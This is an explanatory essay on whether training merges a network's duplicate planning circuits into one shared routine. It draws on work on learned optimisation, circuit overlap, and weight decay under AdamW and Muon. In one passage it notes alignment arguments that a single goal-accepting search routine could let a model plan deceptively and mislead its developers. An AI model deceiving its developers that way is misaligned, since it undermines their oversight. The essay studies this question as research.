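# Does training merge a neural network's duplicate search circuits into one shared routine?

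## What would it mean for a network to hold several copies of a search routine?

A neural network can learn many tasks at once, and several of them may require planning, such as finding a route, ordering a set of jobs, or choosing moves in a game. Training could give the network a separate planning mechanism for each task, or one mechanism that every task uses. Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, expect training to produce a single mechanism, while others doubt it. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because "search", "copy" and "the same circuit" each have several meanings, so a claim can be true under one meaning and false under another.

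### Networks and how they learn

A neural network is a large collection of simple units arranged in layers. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by an adjustable number called a weight, adds the products, and applies a fixed function to the sum to get its activation. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. During a pass, the weights stay fixed and the activations depend on the input. Most current language models are transformers. Their layers contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and MLP blocks, which are banks of ordinary units ("neurons") that work on each position separately.

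Training begins with random weights. The network runs on some examples, a formula called the loss measures how wrong its outputs are, and calculus shows which direction to change each weight to reduce the loss. Gradient descent changes all the weights slightly in those directions, then repeats with new examples. It never compares two finished designs, so training might not reach a tidy arrangement of circuits even if it is more efficient than a messy one, because no series of small steps that each reduce the loss leads to it.

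Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In the common version, described by Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, each step subtracts γλθ from a weight θ. Here γ is the learning rate (the step size) and λ sets the strength of the decay, with 0.1 as the usual default for language models. At that default and a learning rate of 0.001, each step removes one ten-thousandth of the weight. If no training example counteracted this shrinkage, the weight would fall to about 37% of its original size in ten thousand steps. Han and colleagues also note that weight decay used to serve mainly to stop networks from overfitting data they saw many times, but in today's large single-pass training runs it mostly keeps the optimisation stable.

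Capacity is how much distinct computation a network of a given size can hold. Sharing weights between tasks saves capacity but risks interference. A weight change that helps one task can harm another, or two tasks can disrupt each other when they are active at the same time.

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simpler functions among those that fit the data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) measures simplicity by the length of the description of the rule plus the length of the description of the data given the rule. Weight decay in effect measures it by the size of the weights. The two measures can give different answers about whether a network with one planner is simpler than a network with three. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) also points out that classical learning theory has a proof connecting good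 generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of models, whereas recent explanations of neural networks appeal to the simplicity of an individual model and have no such proof.

### What counts as a search routine

A circuit is a set of weights that together carry out one identifiable computation. Under the test that the alignment researcher John Wentworth gave in *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022), a search circuit takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it. People rarely plan by "babble and prune", which means generating whole candidate plans and throwing out the bad ones. Someone with a full calendar and a dozen grocery shops around town picks a free hour first and then whichever shop is nearby, without listing complete plans. Wentworth wrote the post because many readers pictured search as babble and prune.

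The test depends only on a circuit's inputs and outputs. The paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* used an earlier, stricter definition which, according to *Searching for Search*, required a system to look through a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective the system represents explicitly. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on johnswentworth's post, objected that the looser test is too broad, because inverting a matrix to fit a line to data also takes in a problem and returns a solution, and nobody would call that deliberation. He seems right about the word "search", but the looser test is more useful for counting copies, since two circuits can duplicate each other's work regardless of their internal mechanisms. Such a circuit could equally be called a "planner".

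A search routine is retargetable if it takes its goal as an input instead of having the goal fixed in its weights. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, accepts any start and end point on a map. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, it works out routes to places in between, such as Sacramento, and each of those is a smaller problem of the same form. Retargetability comes in degrees. A maze solver that accepts any entrance and exit can be retargeted within mazes, but it can't plan a calendar. A network with a separate planner for every task may therefore still have retargetable planners.

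Alignment researchers care about the difference because some arguments that a model could plan deceptively across contexts assume a single routine that accepts any goal. The model could then use skill the routine gained on harmless planning problems to mislead its developers. Wentworth's earlier post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* relies on the same premise in proposing to find the routine inside a model and set its target directly. If a network instead held many narrow planners, there would be less reason to worry about this kind of deception and less reason to hope that Wentworth's proposal would work.

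### Deliveries, mazes and meetings

Suppose one network plans the order in which a van visits a list of addresses, finds a way through a maze, and fits a week's meetings into several people's calendars.

If the network has task-specific copies, it has three separate planners. The maze planner follows corridors from the entrance and marks dead ends. The delivery planner builds a route stop by stop and rejects routes that double back, and the meeting planner fills slots and backtracks when two meetings clash. All three explore options and abandon bad ones, but they share no weights. Setting the maze planner's weights to zero would not affect delivery planning, and learning a better way to spot hopeless options in mazes would not improve meeting planning. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) make the same point about arithmetic in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. If one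 module does sums for calculus and another does sums for physics, a faster method learned in calculus does not carry over to physics. They compare such a network to software full of copy-pasted code.

If the network has a shared routine, one planner in one set of weights does all three jobs. This works only if every problem reaches the planner in the same format, such as a current situation, a set of permitted moves, a cost for each move and a test for being finished.

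| Task | Situation | Permitted move | Cost | Finished when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | Where the van is and what it still carries | Drive to another address | Minutes on the road | The van is empty |
| Maze | The current square | Step to an open neighbouring square | One per step | The square is the exit |
| Meetings | A partly filled timetable | Put one more meeting in a free slot | Inconvenience to those attending | Every meeting has a slot |

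The routing is the set of weights that translate a task's input into this form and carry the plan back to where the task needs it. Setting the shared planner's weights to zero would ruin performance on all three tasks, while a fault in the maze routing would harm only maze performance. A network might also share one planner between deliveries and mazes, which both involve finding routes, and use a separate planner for meetings.

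The table leaves out heuristics, the rules of thumb for which options a planner should try first. Straight-line distance to the exit is a decent guide in a maze but means nothing in a calendar. johnswentworth argues that a general method can generate heuristics by ignoring some of the constraints and using the solution to the easier problem as a guide to the full one. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives straight-line distance. Rohin Shah, replying to the post on retargeting, thought the heuristics in A* "incredibly specific to the setting and goal". A planner for all three tasks would have to receive its heuristics through the routing or produce them itself, and either would take weights. So even in this toy case, it is unclear how much of the work the three tasks share.

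Routing and a shared routine occur together in real networks, at least for arithmetic. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes six months after August. The model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and in later layers turns 14 into February. The same 28 neurons in one layer do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. When the model named the wrong month, the researchers copied its internal state into a plain addition problem, and the model gave the correct sum in 63% of those trials. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to route the sum back to the right month.

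Engineers have also deliberately built planning networks in this shape. In *GOAL*, Drakulic, Michel and Andreoli (2024) trained one network on eight problems, including vehicle routing, job scheduling and packing. A common backbone does most of the computation, and small adapters for each problem handle input and output. The network performed only slightly worse than specialist networks. Because the designers imposed the common backbone, the result shows that sharing can work, but not that training would find it unaided. They also noted that with few tasks and a wide network, the tasks' activations might occupy separate dimensions, so that the tasks pass through the same layers but share almost nothing. To prevent this, they forced every task's input through a narrow common channel.

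### Three meanings of "the same circuit"

Two tasks can use the same weights, run the same algorithm in different weights, or produce the same patterns of activation. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that researchers rarely distinguish between such possibilities. The evidence on shared planners is hard to interpret without that distinction.

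The claim that training merges copies is a claim about weights. One obvious way to test it is to disable the circuit for one task and measure whether performance on another drops, though the result depends on the size of the components used to define a circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) ran this test on six tasks in five language models. When circuits were built from whole attention heads and MLP blocks, disabling another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as disabling its own. When circuits were built from single neurons, disabling a task's own circuit did far more damage, and only closely related tasks had much overlap. The result also depends on the method used to find the circuits. Two standard methods applied to the same task agreed on 23% of the large components that either one selected, while one of those methods found circuits for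 *different* tasks that overlapped by 56%. A claim that two tasks share a circuit is therefore weak unless it specifies the component size and the method.

A single model can also implement the same algorithm in different weights. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave three vision-language models matching problems as text and as pictures, such as counting the bananas in a list and counting them in an image. On average, the text and image circuits shared only 18% of their components. The researchers could still swap the part that reads the question, or the part that produces the answer, from one circuit into the other with little loss in performance, but swapping the part that processes the list or picture reduced performance a lot. These models therefore have something close to separate text and image copies of the routines for reading the question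 and producing the answer, while they process the list and the picture with different routines.

Whether two algorithms count as the same depends on how loosely we describe them. Earlier researchers found seemingly quite different circuits in networks that had learned clock arithmetic (adding and keeping the remainder), but *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that these circuits share one underlying geometry. The delivery, maze and meeting planners already run the same algorithm if we describe it loosely enough, as "explores options and drops the bad ones", but they would fit that description whether or not training had merged them.

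Activation patterns are the easiest thing to measure but the least reliable guide to whether two circuits compute the same function. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyzes this exactly in a two-layer linear network with hidden activations W₁x and output W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged but can change the hidden activations. The paper uses this freedom to arrange the activations in the shape of an elephant. Matching activations can also support different functions. Networks with the smallest possible weights have much less freedom, because the task and data determine how similar the activations for any two inputs must be. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) finds that one function can have many internal geometries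 in nonlinear networks too.

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama does arithmetic on months by ordinary base-10 addition, with the same neurons it uses for plain sums. Yet its activations place the months in a circle, which suggests that it counts round them as on a clock face. Someone comparing activations for months and for numbers could easily have concluded that the two tasks had separate circuits.

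### Task-specific copies and redundant copies

A task-specific copy does the same kind of work as another circuit, but for a different task. A redundant copy does the same work for the same task, as a spare maze planner would beside the one in use. Kumar and colleagues call duplicated circuits redundant even when each serves a different context, but those are task-specific copies under the definitions here.

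Neural networks can contain redundant copies. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave a drink to someone, and has to supply "Mary". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing the name. Removing all three changes the model's margin in favour of the right name by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three and the eight together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate removals. Such redundancy undermines the disabling test, because a circuit can perform a task and still seem dispensable when an investigator removes it.

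Training might remove duplicate search circuits more readily when they serve the same task than when they serve different ones. If two circuits both solve mazes, either can shrink with little loss of accuracy as long as the other stays, and weight decay constantly shrinks both. But if a network has one planner for mazes and another for deliveries, losing either immediately reduces accuracy on its task. Before the maze planner could go, the network would need new connections to route maze inputs into the delivery planner and the results back out. While the maze planner works well, there is hardly any error left for gradient descent to reduce by building those connections. When the maze planner does make a mistake, a small change to its own weights may correct it and leave both planners in place.

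## Why expect training to compress many planners into one?

Researchers who expect a single shared routine mostly argue from compression. A network with several copies of similar machinery is larger than it needs to be, and they think training tends to end at compact solutions. In 2019 they gave reasons why a network might learn to search instead of storing answers, and in 2022 they added reasons why it might hold one search routine instead of many. The case for the first claim is stronger, and it is easy to become just as confident in the second without noticing.

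### From stored answers to search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) considers a network that has to output a path through a maze. Training could store the path turn by turn, but if the path passes 10,000 junctions with two exits each, that takes 10,000 bits, whereas a programmer can write a general maze solver in a few hundred characters. A training process that selects for short descriptions might therefore produce such a solver even if it saw only one maze. On this view, a searching network is a "highly-compressed version" of its own policy, the rule that maps each situation to an action, because the weights need to encode only how to look for good actions.

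The paper also gives a small model of when search pays. It measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. Training has P bits to spend on an environment with N different instances, each of which needs its own policy. It can spend some of P on a search routine that contributes x bits whenever the network runs. Building that routine costs f(x), and training must divide the remainder among the N instances. Each instance then gets

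(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, and the model supposes that training picks the x that makes this total largest. Take P = 10,000 and f(x) = x², figures chosen only for illustration. With two instances the best x is 1, so search supplies 1 bit out of about 5,000. With 100 instances the best x is 50, and search supplies 50 bits out of 125. With 200 instances training spends everything on the search routine, which supplies all 100 bits. A more varied environment dilutes stored answers but not search.

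The formula counts f(x) only once, however large N is. Hubinger and colleagues defend this in a footnote by arguing that optimisation is a general algorithm that looks much the same in any environment. But counting f(x) once assumes that one routine serves every instance, which is reasonable for 200 mazes and much less obvious for a mix of mazes, deliveries and meetings. If the instances fall into K tasks and each task needs its own planner, the term becomes K·f(x). Ten tasks of 100 instances each, with ten planners and ten times as much training, then give the same result per instance as one task did: search supplies 50 bits out of 125. One routine for all thousand instances would supply about 316 bits to each. Sharing would therefore be better if it were possible, but the model explains search equally well without it.

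The paper's best-known example has a similar gap. The same high-level strategy, a tree search guided by heuristics, works for Go, chess and shogi. But in the strongest programs of the time, people had written the tree search by hand and training supplied the heuristics. The example shows that one search method can work for all three games, but not that training would discover it.

### From many planners to one

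Wentworth thinks training implicitly selects for compactness as well as performance, so a system that faces varied problems will end up with "a smaller number of more general pieces" where it can. A general search routine is one such piece.

Wentworth expects compactness because solutions that use fewer weights fill more of the space of possible weight settings, so training is more likely to find them. They fill more of it because the weights a solution doesn't use can take any value. Suppose each weight has 16 distinguishable values and a solution needs each weight it uses at one particular value. A solution that uses ten weights fills about one part in a trillion of the space, while one that uses five fills about one part in a million. Wentworth thinks this is also the main reason that networks with far more weights than they need can generalise at all.

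He also argues that because search often breaks a problem into smaller ones, as A* does with a long route, a planner that can take each subproblem as a new goal is more useful and more compact than one with a single built-in goal. Such recursion favours planners that accept any goal within a task, but whether it favours sharing between tasks depends on the subproblems. A maze breaks down into smaller mazes, which a maze planner can handle alone. A delivery round with promised arrival times contains both a route-finding problem and a timetabling problem, so it could use the machinery for both solving mazes and scheduling meetings. Recursion is most likely to produce a shared routine on tasks like this, provided the network can run the same weights repeatedly, which is hard within one forward pass.

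Wentworth argues that heuristics depend mostly on the environment and only a little on the goal. He is answering the objection that mazes and calendars call for different heuristics, which seems to favor separate planners. Someone short of time does well to look for a free slot first, whether they are planning a meeting, a holiday or a workout, while someone with an empty calendar gains little from that rule for any of them. He explains this pattern by the constraints shared by problems in one environment, such as limited time, limited money and the speed of travel. A planner can also store solutions to recurring subproblems.

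If he is right, tasks set in the same environment could share heuristics as well as a search method. That would help a language model, because most of its tasks concern the same world, but it would help much less in a network trained on abstract mazes and calendars, which have hardly any constraints in common.

Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Wentworth's post, pointed out a pressure that Wentworth had missed. Agents keep meeting problems they have never seen before and so cannot have memorised. Where failure is fatal, this selects directly for generality, whether or not there is any bias toward compactness. Developers create a similar pressure when they avoid repeating training examples. Wentworth agreed that the point was important.

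New examples are strong evidence against stored answers but weaker evidence against multiple planners. A maze planner can solve mazes it has never seen, so training on new mazes creates no pressure to replace it with something broader. Narrow planners would fail on a new *kind* of problem, or on one that mixes several kinds, like the delivery round with promised times. The pressure toward a shared routine therefore depends on how often training includes such problems, not just on the number of new examples.

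### What sharing would save

Suppose that ten tasks each need a planner of 1 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, mostly weights). Ten separate planners use 10 million parameters. A shared routine needs one planner plus routing, or an adapter, for each task. If each adapter takes 100,000 parameters, the total is 2 million. With adapters of 900,000 parameters, the total reaches 10 million, so merging saves parameters only if the adapters are smaller than that.

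For n tasks and planners of size S, sharing costs less as long as each adapter is smaller than S(n − 1)/n.

| Tasks | Separate planners | One planner and 100,000-parameter adapters | Largest adapter at which sharing breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 million | 1.2 million | 500,000 |
| 3 | 3 million | 1.3 million | about 667,000 |
| 10 | 10 million | 2 million | 900,000 |
| 100 | 100 million | 11 million | 990,000 |

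These calculations assume that a general planner is no larger than a narrow one, but it might well be larger. For example, a delivery planner can save effort by rejecting routes that cross themselves, and a planner that also arranges meetings would need that rule as well as others for calendars. With ten tasks, the shared planner could grow to 9 million parameters before it lost its advantage, but with two tasks it could grow to only 1.8 million.

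The size of the adapters is harder to guess. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters, in which adjusting only 200 parameters for one new task gave 90% of the performance that came from adjusting all of them. That is encouraging, but RoBERTa had already learned to turn text into a form that its later layers could use. An adapter for mazes would have to turn a grid into situations, moves and costs, and describing a planning problem well can be much of the difficulty.

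The saving also depends on how simplicity is measured. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) lists parameter count as one standard measure. At 16 bits per parameter, separate planners in the ten-task example take 160 million bits and a shared one takes 32 million. But if the ten planners were identical, a program could store one and copy it nine times, so the duplicates would add almost nothing to the network's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Volume counts every copy in full, because the weights in each copy have to stay near values that work. So although the compression argument usually refers to short descriptions, the step from many planners to one depends on volume or another measure that counts each copy.

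Urdshals and colleagues prove that, for a large number n of training examples, a suitable code can specify a good enough model in about λ log n bits. The learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly the volume of acceptable weight settings shrinks as the standard for "acceptable" rises. If every parameter matters independently, λ is half the number of parameters, and in simple cases each parameter that is free to vary lowers λ by 1/2. Sharing in the ten-task example saves 8 million parameters. If all of them matter, sharing lowers λ by 4 million, which shortens the code by roughly 120 million bits when there are a billion training examples.

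The same calculation also counts errors on every example. Spread over a billion examples, the saving of 120 million bits is 0.12 bits per example, so the calculation would favour ten specialised planners if they predicted the data better than a shared one by more than that on average. With a trillion examples, they would need an advantage of only 0.00016 bits per example, because total error grows in proportion to the data while the saving from sharing grows only with its logarithm. In large training runs, volume therefore favours a shared planner only if sharing barely reduces accuracy.

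### Does gradient descent select for compactness?

Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, disputed the argument's first step. A short program can be very inefficient to run. The shortest program for sorting a list, for example, is probably one that shuffles it at random until it is in order. Human programmers favour short programs because they save the programmers' own time, he wrote, but gradient descent adjusts the weights of a computation with a fixed number of steps and a fixed amount of memory. Search takes up steps and memory that the network could use for good direct rules. Hubinger and colleagues had allowed for something like this, since they expected a penalty on description length to favour search and a penalty on running time to discourage it. Vendrov made an exception for tasks such as randomised mazes, which have too few regularities for direct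 rules to help much.

Running time is less of a problem for merging than for search itself. An ordinary network runs all its weights on every forward pass, whatever the task, so replacing ten planners with one frees some of a fixed set of weights for other uses. Merging increases running time only if the general planner needs more steps than a specialised one to find an equally good plan.

Vendrov also argued that gradient descent selects for weights with a small norm, a measure of their overall size, and not for short descriptions. Vladimir Nesov replied in the comments that gradient descent could favour short descriptions without measuring them. It starts from a random point and selects by behaviour, so if behaviours with short descriptions fill more of the weight space, it will tend to find them.

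Vendrov's counterexample was a model consisting of a single N × N matrix. In general, the shortest description of what such a model does is the matrix itself. He granted that some simpler behaviours each fill more volume than any one complex behaviour. But a matrix chosen at random is almost certain to be invertible, meaning that it loses no information about its input, and these more complex cases together fill nearly the whole space. Similarly, a particular one-planner solution might fill more volume than any particular ten-planner solution, while the ten-planner solutions could fill more volume in total because there are so many more of them. Wentworth's argument compares solutions one at a time, so it does not settle which kind fills more volume in total.

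Vendrov objected in the comments on Wentworth's post. If good solutions leave most weights free, he argued, developers should be able to distil a model like GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, by training a network 10 to 100 times smaller to imitate it. He thought they could shrink it only about twofold before performance fell sharply. That was a rough estimate from 2022, so it doesn't show what distillation can achieve now.

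Even at the time, Lucius Bushnaq did not think it counted against the volume argument. He replied that a solution with half its directions free would already be very broad, and he doubted that free directions always correspond to weights that can be deleted. Suppose a network's output depends only on the product of two weights, which has to be 6. The weights could be 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or any other pair with that product, so the solutions form a curve. But neither weight can be zero, so neither can be deleted.

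Distillation is a poor test of whether training merges circuits. The small network learns from scratch, so its success shows only that a compact solution exists. The large network might still have ten planners where the small one has one.

Compressing the original network is a more direct test. Urdshals and colleagues did this with Pythia, a family of open language models, on models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer permitted values until the loss rose by a set amount. Over a large part of training, the number of values a model needed rose linearly with its estimated learning coefficient, with a very close fit (R² = 0.98). This is good evidence that volume measures something real about a network's complexity. But over the same period, each model needed more values as training went on, so the networks as a whole became less compressible, although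 some circuits may have merged along the way.

The disagreement about norms narrowed when Bushnaq told Vendrov that he had some mathematics suggesting that a small norm and a short description might be roughly equivalent. The fewer independent features a network computes, and the smaller they are, the broader the region of parameter space its solution fills. He guessed that penalising large weights would have a similar effect, by limiting how much information the parts of a network exchange. Vendrov said that his view depended on whether such an equivalence holds.

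Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, later proved a related result for an idealised Bayesian learner, which considers all weight settings at once and updates its confidence in each as data arrives. Take any weight setting w that predicts the data well. The learner's total error is at most the error of w, plus a small tolerance for each example, plus

C = −log₂(fraction of the weight space that gives nearly the same outputs as w).

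C plays the same role as program length in Solomonoff induction, an ideal form of learning that considers every possible program and gives more weight to short ones. A solution that fills a millionth of the space has a C of about 20 bits. Because C depends on volume, duplicate planners increase it. Bushnaq doubts that the correspondence with program length is complete. He thinks that in some architectures, some short programs probably take many bits to specify in the network's weights, and he could not rule this out even for transformers that write out their reasoning. The proof also doesn't settle whether solutions with a small norm fill a large volume, the question on which he and Vendrov disagreed.

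Wentworth's post made Vendrov substantially more inclined to expect networks to learn something like A*, despite the extra computation, mainly because general methods for producing heuristics exist. He accepted the argument from recursion only for recurrent networks, which pass information through the same weights repeatedly, and he still thought the compression argument was wrong. His concession that networks might learn to search did not cover how many search routines they would have.

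Gradient descent is also very different from Bushnaq's idealised learner. *Proof idea*, an earlier note by Bushnaq, calls it a "cheap bargain bin" approximation, and its small steps can miss a good algorithm, as Hubinger and colleagues had warned. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a discussant, Kaarel, gave Bushnaq an example. The correct answer is 1 if an odd number of certain inputs are 1, and a network has to learn which inputs those are. Simple linear algebra can identify them, but the network struggles. Bushnaq did not regard such cases as evidence against his view, because he had never claimed that training could find everything a person could.

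Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, tested a training objective that rewards short descriptions. On an algorithmic task, a simple solution that generalised well scored best under this objective, but standard optimisers starting from random weights failed to find it.

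## Does weight decay make extra copies expensive?

Weight decay is the easiest of the proposed pressures to quantify, because developers choose its strength and a short calculation gives the penalty for an extra copy. The calculation assumes that training minimises the loss plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, called an L2 penalty. If so, one planner usually incurs a smaller penalty than several. But the assumption depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, and it mostly fails for the optimisers that train large language models.

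### The price of a copy under an L2 penalty

The simplest possible circuit is a chain of L weights, one per layer, that together multiply a signal by s. Suppose a chain of four weights has to multiply its signal by 16. The weights could be 16, 1, 1 and 1, whose squares add up to 259, or they could all be 2, whose squares add up to 16. For a fixed product, the sum of squares is smallest when the weights are equal. Each weight is then s^(1/L), so the chain costs at least

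L·s^(2/L).

Now suppose the network has k redundant copies of the chain and adds their outputs together. Each copy has to multiply the signal by only s/k, so the copies cost

k·L·(s/k)^(2/L) = k^(1−2/L) · L·s^(2/L).

Splitting the work among k copies therefore multiplies the weight decay penalty by k^(1−2/L). With two layers the exponent is zero, so extra copies don't increase the penalty. With four layers, two copies have 1.41 times the penalty of one, which raises the total in the example from 16 to 22.6. With ten layers, the factor for two copies is 1.74, and it approaches 2 as layers are added.

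An equal split also has the highest penalty. If one copy supplies 12 of the 16 and the other supplies 4, the penalty is 21.9, and with a split of 15 and 1 it is 19.5. So in a network with more than two layers, once one redundant copy supplies more than the other, the penalty falls as that copy's share grows.

Task-specific copies can't divide the work like this, so two chains at full strength have a total weight-decay penalty of 32. A shared chain has a penalty of 16 plus the penalty for routing. The total is lowest when the chain's own first and last weights do the routing, with a separate pair for each task, and both tasks share the two middle weights. The penalty is then at least 22.6. If both tasks use the same input, only the last weight has to be separate for each task, and the penalty drops to about 19.

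Gradient descent with a decay strength of λ minimises the loss plus λ/2 times the sum of squared weights, because the slope of that penalty is λ times the weight, which is what decay subtracts. Sharing reduces the sum of squares by 9.4, so at λ = 0.1 it lowers the penalty by 0.47. In this toy case, sharing would lower the total as long as it raised the two tasks' combined loss by less than 0.47. The calculation leaves out interference and assumes that each task can ignore the output from the other's exit.

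The result carries over from chains of single weights to larger circuits if they use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged, so the layers can balance just as the four weights did. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019) considers a network that adds up the outputs of several deep subnetworks without biases (constants that a unit adds to its input). In the version of any such network with the lowest weight-decay penalty, each subnetwork's layers all have the same norm. *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression* (2022) shows that weight decay on parallel subnetworks amounts to a penalty on each subnetwork's strength raised to the power 2/L, the same exponent as in the chain. With more than two layers, such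 a penalty favours a few strong subnetworks over many weak ones.

Transformers fit this picture less well because their normalisation layers rescale activations to a standard size. Xie and Li (2024) point out in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that only the direction of the weights before such a layer matters, not their size. Training could therefore shrink all of those weights together until they incurred almost no weight decay penalty, however many copies they contained.

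### Sharing between tasks in shallow networks

In a two-layer network, merging redundant copies of a unit doesn't reduce the weight-decay penalty, but sharing a unit between tasks does. A ReLU unit has a list of input weights, w, and a list of output weights, v. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) shows that once the two lists have equal norms, the squared penalty on them is equivalent to the product of their norms, ‖w‖·‖v‖. Suppose two tasks need the same unit, its input weights have norm 1, and each task needs an output weight of 1. A shared unit has the output list (1, 1), whose norm is √2, so its penalty is about 1.41. Two separate units have a penalty of 1 each, or 2 in total. For a hundred tasks, the penalty is 10 with a shared unit and 100 with separate units.

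*Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) proves the general result that, for ReLU and similar units, weight decay favours networks in which every output depends on the same few units over networks in which each output depends on its own few units. This is the closest result in the theory to a proof that weight decay promotes sharing. *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (2024) adds that the tasks need not resemble each other. It studies networks with one layer of hidden units that fit several sets of labels to the same data, and finds that the best joint solution can differ greatly from the solutions that separate networks would find.

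In both results, the tasks read the same inputs, so the network doesn't need to route different inputs to the shared units, as it would for a planner that handles both mazes and calendars. Each unit in these results also computes one simple feature, whereas a planner carries out many steps in sequence.

These results also describe the solutions with the lowest weight-decay penalty, which training may not reach. *PathProx* (2022) reports that ordinary gradient descent with weight decay seldom finds the sparse solutions that several theoretical papers had shown to exist. It proposes a different training algorithm that works directly with the product of norms. If gradient descent usually misses sparse solutions that would save single units, there is little reason to expect it to merge whole planners.

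### AdamW and Muon change the price

AdamW, the most widely used optimiser for language models, is Adam with weight decay applied as a separate step. Adam divides each weight's average recent gradient by the gradient's typical size, so a steady gradient moves the weight by about one learning rate per step, even if the gradient is tiny. With a decay coefficient λ of 0.1, decay moves a weight of 0.03 by only 0.003 times the learning rate per step. Decay balances a steady gradient only when the weight reaches 1/λ, which is 10.

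Xie and Li proved this as a theorem. If AdamW settles at a fixed set of weights, those weights satisfy the standard conditions for minimising the original loss under the constraint that no weight exceeds 1/λ in magnitude. The loss has zero gradient with respect to any weight strictly inside that limit, so AdamW isn't trading accuracy against total weight as an L2 penalty would. The theorem requires AdamW to compute each gradient from the whole dataset. The learning rate must never increase, and its sum over all steps must be infinite. AdamW's two averaging constants, β₁ and β₂, must also satisfy β₁ ≤ β₂ < 1. The theorem does not establish whether AdamW will settle.

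Xie and Li tested the limit on a small two-layer transformer, with decay strengths (λ) of 1 and 2. The largest weight stayed within the limit when β₁ and β₂ were equal, or were set to 0.9 and 0.95. It exceeded the limit with the common default of 0.9 and 0.999, because the learning rate times λ was too large compared with 1 − β₂.

Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each layer's weights as a matrix and limits a different quantity, the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) shows that Muon with weight decay tends toward solutions that minimise the loss while keeping every matrix's spectral norm at or below 1/λ. The convergence theorem assumes a smooth loss, gradient noise of limited variance, and a learning rate that starts below 1/λ and shrinks at a suitable rate. The limit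 on the norm holds under much weaker assumptions. If every update has a norm of at most b, decay pulls the weights' norm down toward b/λ or below, even if training never converges.

Neither paper discusses copies, but the effect of adding one follows from the definitions of the two quantities. Suppose a second planner uses rows and columns of the weight matrices that the first leaves empty. The largest weight in the network is then the larger of the two planners' largest weights, and the spectral norm of each matrix is the larger of the two planners' spectral norms for that matrix. Adding a planner no stronger than the first therefore raises neither quantity. The table below gives the lowest value each quantity can take for the chain of four weights with a total strength of 16.

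| Arrangement | Sum of squares | Largest weight | Largest spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain for one task | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Two redundant chains for one task | 22.6 | 1.68 | 2 |
| Two task-specific chains | 32 | 2 | 2 |
| One shared chain with routing for two tasks | 22.6 | 2 | 2.38 |

Under AdamW's limit, two task-specific chains need no larger weights than one shared chain, and redundant copies help. If the limit were 1.8, one chain could multiply its signal by at most 10.5, short of the required 16, while two chains together could reach 21. The shared chain is the hardest arrangement to fit under Muon's limit, because the matrices where the two tasks join and separate need larger spectral norms. So if either limit constrained the weights, it would not favor merging planners, and it could favor keeping them apart.

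Both limits are probably too loose to matter at usual settings. With λ = 0.1, the limits on each weight and on the spectral norm are both 10. A unit that sums a thousand inputs of size 1 with random signs needs weights of only about 0.03 to produce an output of size 1, so the limit on each weight is about 300 times what it needs. A matrix with a spectral norm of 10 can make a signal ten times larger in a single layer.

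Gradient noise complicates the result for AdamW. Language models compute each gradient from a small batch of text, so gradients vary from step to step. Xie and Li found that their limit still described the largest weight well when each batch held half the dataset, but they think weights are unlikely to reach it under heavy noise. The noise inflates the number that Adam divides by, so a steady gradient moves the weight by much less than a full learning rate. Decay then balances the gradient at a much smaller weight, and AdamW should behave somewhat more like gradient descent with an L2 penalty whose strength differs for each weight. This is an inference from their argument, and nobody seems to have worked out what it implies for duplicate circuits. In a real training run, AdamW's penalty on an extra copy therefore probably lies somewhere between zero and the L2 penalty.

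Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) propose a variant called cautious weight decay, which shrinks a weight only when the optimiser's own step is moving it toward zero. This removes the limits altogether. Once training reaches a set of equally good solutions, the weights drift through that set until no nearby solution makes some weights smaller without making others larger. Two redundant planners could stop there with any division of the work, because shrinking one would mean enlarging the other. Cautious weight decay lowered the final loss in language models of up to 2 billion parameters, so developers have a practical reason to adopt it, even though it would do nothing to merge such planners.

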